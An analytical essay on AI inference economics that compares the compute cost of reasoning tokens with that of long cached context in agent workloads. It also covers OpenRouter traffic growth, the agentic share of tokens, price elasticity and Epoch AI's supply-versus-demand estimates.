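The usual rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, and many large models use only some of theirs. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token. The rule and the parameter counts appear in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Models also have to relate each token to earlier ones, which takes more work as the text gets longer.

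A model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. It generates a completion one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again, which for Kimi K2.6 means 500 gigabytes. Providers spread each read across many users by serving them at once. In Epoch AI's simplified model of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with 100 simultaneous users, reading 8,000 prompt tokens for each user takes about 100 milliseconds and writing 1,000 output tokens for each takes about 920. An output token therefore occupies the rack more than 70 times as long as a prompt token. With about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the ratio drops to four or less.

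Cached tokens skip most of this processing, but they still take up memory, and the model consults them for every new token it writes.

If reasoning models handled half of all tokens, with the same mix of prompts, completions and caching as other models, their share of compute would depend on their size. They would use 25 percent of the compute if they had a third as many active parameters on average as other models, and 75 percent if they had three times as many. The developers of Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the leading reasoning models in the study, have not published the models' sizes.

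### What reasoning adds to one request

A single request shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a customer sends a 6,000-token prompt, and the model writes 150 tokens without reasoning or 2,000 with it. The provider charges five times as much for an output token as for an uncached prompt token, and a tenth as much for a cached prompt token. The table gives costs as multiples of the price of one uncached prompt token.

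| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 6,150 | 8,000 | 1.3 |
| Generated tokens | 150 | 2,000 | 13 |
| Cost, nothing cached | 6,750 | 16,000 | 2.4 |
| Cost, whole prompt cached | 1,350 | 10,600 | 7.9 |

Under the two-operations rule, the amount of arithmetic increases by a factor of 1.3 if the model processes the whole prompt from scratch, and by a factor of up to 13 if the whole prompt comes from the cache.

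If the average OpenRouter request in late 2025 used 250 reasoning tokens, as estimated earlier, reasoning made up 4 percent of the tokens. At the same prices, it would have made up 16 percent of the cost without caching and 48 percent if every prompt had come from the cache.

Prices are only a rough measure of compute, since they also reflect competition, discounts and profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50 percent on its GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost. If so, a dollar spent on Kimi pays for about twice as much compute as a dollar spent on GPT.

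### Do agents spend their tokens on reasoning or on rereading?

Two experiments with agents help separate the effect of reasoning from that of long, repeated context. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with two fairly small open-weight models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. They tested each model, with and without reasoning, on five benchmarks covering data analysis, general assistance, software engineering and terminal work. With reasoning on, thinking made up 45.8 to 67.6 percent of Gemma's output, depending on the benchmark, and 29.0 to 40.7 percent of Qwen's.

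Reasoning is thus a large part of these agents' output, but they generate far fewer tokens than they take in as input. On SWE-bench Pro, the software engineering benchmark, the context grew to between 69,000 and 80,000 tokens on average. Across the experiments, 84.6 to 99.5 percent of input tokens came from the cache. With so little new input to process, the models spent 91.0 to 98.6 percent of their running time generating output. A busy commercial service may get a smaller share of its input from the cache, because the contexts of many simultaneous agents can exceed the chips' memory, and the provider then has to discard some of the cached text and process it again later.

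Reasoning sometimes made the agents cheaper to run. On the data-analysis benchmark ADE-Bench, Gemma averaged 18 turns per task with reasoning and 109 without. One run without reasoning lasted 786 turns because the model got stuck in a loop of failed file edits. Across the benchmark, Gemma attempted 2,757 file edits without reasoning, and 95.4 percent of them failed. Its context averaged 60,300 tokens without reasoning and 37,200 with it. Qwen also tended to take more turns without reasoning, though the difference was smaller.

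Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models made four attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. A task used, on average, about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem about code, and 1,200 times as many as a multi-round chat about code. Input accounted for most of the cost even with caching, because the agent sent its entire history back to the model in every round. Some of these tokens achieved nothing, as accuracy stopped improving at intermediate cost and the most expensive attempts involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

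Output takes nearly all of the time, while input accounts for most of the money. For example, suppose an agent step reads 70,000 cached tokens and writes 500. At the prices in the earlier example, the reading costs as much as 7,000 uncached prompt tokens and the writing as much as 2,500, so input makes up 74 percent of the bill even though the chips can spend most of the step generating output.

Long and repeated context therefore adds much more to the number of tokens than reasoning does. The averages from Aubakirova and colleagues also support this, since longer prompts account for about 95 percent of the growth in the average request's token count between early 2024 and late 2025.

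However, reasoning does add to the number of input tokens. According to Yuan and colleagues, an agent's reasoning stays in its context until it has finished the user's request, so 500 tokens of reasoning in the first of 20 steps are counted again as input in each of the other 19. Better reasoning may also be why developers give agents long tasks at all, but neither experiment tests this.

### Agents took over after the study ended

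OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew roughly 30-fold between late 2025 and late November 2026, to 210 trillion tokens. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the growth down by month, using the same definition of agentic tokens as the earlier paper on stock returns. The table shows selected months.

| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
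|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 15.4% |
| June 2025 | 9.7 | 8.5% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| November 2025 | 26.6 | 11.8% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| February 2026 | 47.9 | 44.8% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

The bump in May 2025 probably comes from the single large account that Aubakirova and colleagues identified in their own data on tool use.

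These figures cast doubt on the OpenRouter study's claim that demand for agents drove the rise of reasoning models. From June to September 2025, the agentic share of tokens stayed between 8.2 and 8.7 percent, while the reasoning-model share kept climbing. In November, reasoning models handled more than half of all tokens, but agentic requests made up only 11.8 percent of the total. Even if every agentic token went through a reasoning model, at least three-quarters of the reasoning models' tokens came from other requests.

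However, the agentic count would miss the final answer in each loop. It would also miss the work of any coding app that has the model write its commands as ordinary text, and this gap could be large because so much of OpenRouter's traffic that November was programming.

Agentic tokens account for about 81 percent of the growth between November 2025 and September 2026. Non-agentic tokens grew nearly fivefold over the same period.

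Borri and colleagues also report a classification of about 0.1 percent of requests from June to October 2026. Agent tasks, such as carrying out a workflow, accounted for 33.3 percent of the sampled tokens, and coding accounted for 33.2 percent. Agent requests averaged 48,282 tokens, coding requests 61,007 and all other requests 9,477. Dividing the token shares by these averages shows that agent and coding requests together made up about 26 percent of the sampled requests but two-thirds of the tokens.

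The same division gives an overall average of about 21,000 tokens per request, about 3.3 times the 6,400 of late 2025. Since monthly traffic grew about 18-fold, the number of requests must have grown five or six times. This split is rough because the two averages come from different samples, but longer prompts clearly explain only part of the growth. Agents also add to the number of requests, because each step an agent takes is a new request.

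### Spending grew more slowly than tokens

According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid tokens grew 44-fold between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November 2026. Spending grew only 7.6-fold, because the average price per token fell by 83 percent. The figures come from OpenRouter and exclude free models, reseller traffic and requests that customers pay for through their own accounts with a provider.

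Total compute would have risen 7.6-fold if the average compute per token had fallen as fast as the average price, and 44-fold if it had not fallen at all. The actual increase is probably in between, because smaller models and more caching reduce both compute and price, whereas thinner margins and cheaper hardware reduce only the price.

Whether cheaper tokens lead to higher spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises for each percent that the price falls. At an elasticity of 1, spending stays the same when prices fall. Above 1, spending rises, which people in the AI industry often call the Jevons paradox. OpenRouter estimated the elasticity at 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third, and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to 16 November. In the latest four-week comparison, use rose 39 percent and spending hardly changed.

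The investor Paul Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, took the same data to mean that elasticity is falling toward zero. Flat spending implies an elasticity of about 1. At zero, price cuts would not increase use, and spending would fall as fast as prices.

The 2025 study estimated an elasticity close to zero. The investor Tunguz (2025) concluded from it that developers of closed models had kept their pricing power, because open-weight models cost 10 to 100 times less and still had only about a quarter of the market. But the study compared different models over the same period, while the 2026 estimates follow the whole platform as its average price falls. Expensive models tend to be better, so they can attract as much use as cheap ones even if customers care a lot about price. A comparison across models can therefore show almost no effect of price.

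OpenAI's temporary discount on two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026 comes closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price. Customers clearly respond to price. However, most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers, so total demand must have responded much less than demand for the discounted models.

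Estimates based on the average price have a different weakness, because the average can fall without any model becoming cheaper. Suppose customers buy 1 trillion tokens at $2 per million, and a new model then attracts another 9 trillion at $0.20. Use rises tenfold, spending goes from $2 million to $3.8 million, and the average price falls by 81 percent. The implied elasticity is about 1.4, although no price has changed. The estimates also count any growth from better models or new kinds of agents as a response to price. The second-quarter estimate of 5.5 is therefore unlikely to reflect price alone.

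Demirer and colleagues used 2025 data to estimate short-run elasticities just above 1 and saw limited scope for Jevons effects. OpenRouter's latest figure is close to theirs. If both are about right, further price cuts will add many tokens but little revenue.

### How demand compares with supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could generate if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimated capacity falls sharply as prompts get longer, from 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, to 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

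The figure for the longest prompts is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, so the chips in its estimate process all 128,000 tokens from scratch. The agents Yuan and colleagues tested, however, read most of their input from the cache.

Epoch AI found that both Google's token count and an estimate for all providers had been growing about tenfold a year. It also calculated that software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if they all used as much as Meta's employees, or as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers. Most engineers use far less, so this range measures potential demand.

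With the shortest prompts, capacity is five times the upper demand estimate of 4 billion. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand will catch up in about 18 months. With the longest prompts, the same demand is eight times capacity.

Supply may be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed in May. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, reported in November that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the 18 months become about two years. Spending on compute is also rising much more slowly than OpenRouter's traffic, at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

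Epoch AI's forecast uses OpenRouter's data for its assumed request sizes, but not for its tenfold growth rate. OpenRouter's own traffic grew about three times as fast. Epoch AI based the 8,000-token prompt and 1,000-token completion on the OpenRouter study, and rounded up to match a common hardware benchmark. It cites the study's average completion as about 800 tokens, twice the 400 that Aubakirova and colleagues report in their paper. The 25,000-token prompt for coding agents also comes partly from the study.

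Epoch AI also assumes eight prompt tokens per output token for Google, which converts Google's 1.2 billion tokens per second into about 130 million output tokens per second. With 6,000-token prompts and 400-token completions, the result would be 75 million. If people who search and chat on Google send much shorter prompts than OpenRouter's programmers, say two tokens per output token, it would be 400 million. That is still only 2 percent of the 20 billion that Epoch AI estimates for short prompts, so the choice of ratio does not change its conclusion that the chips could serve all of Google's users.
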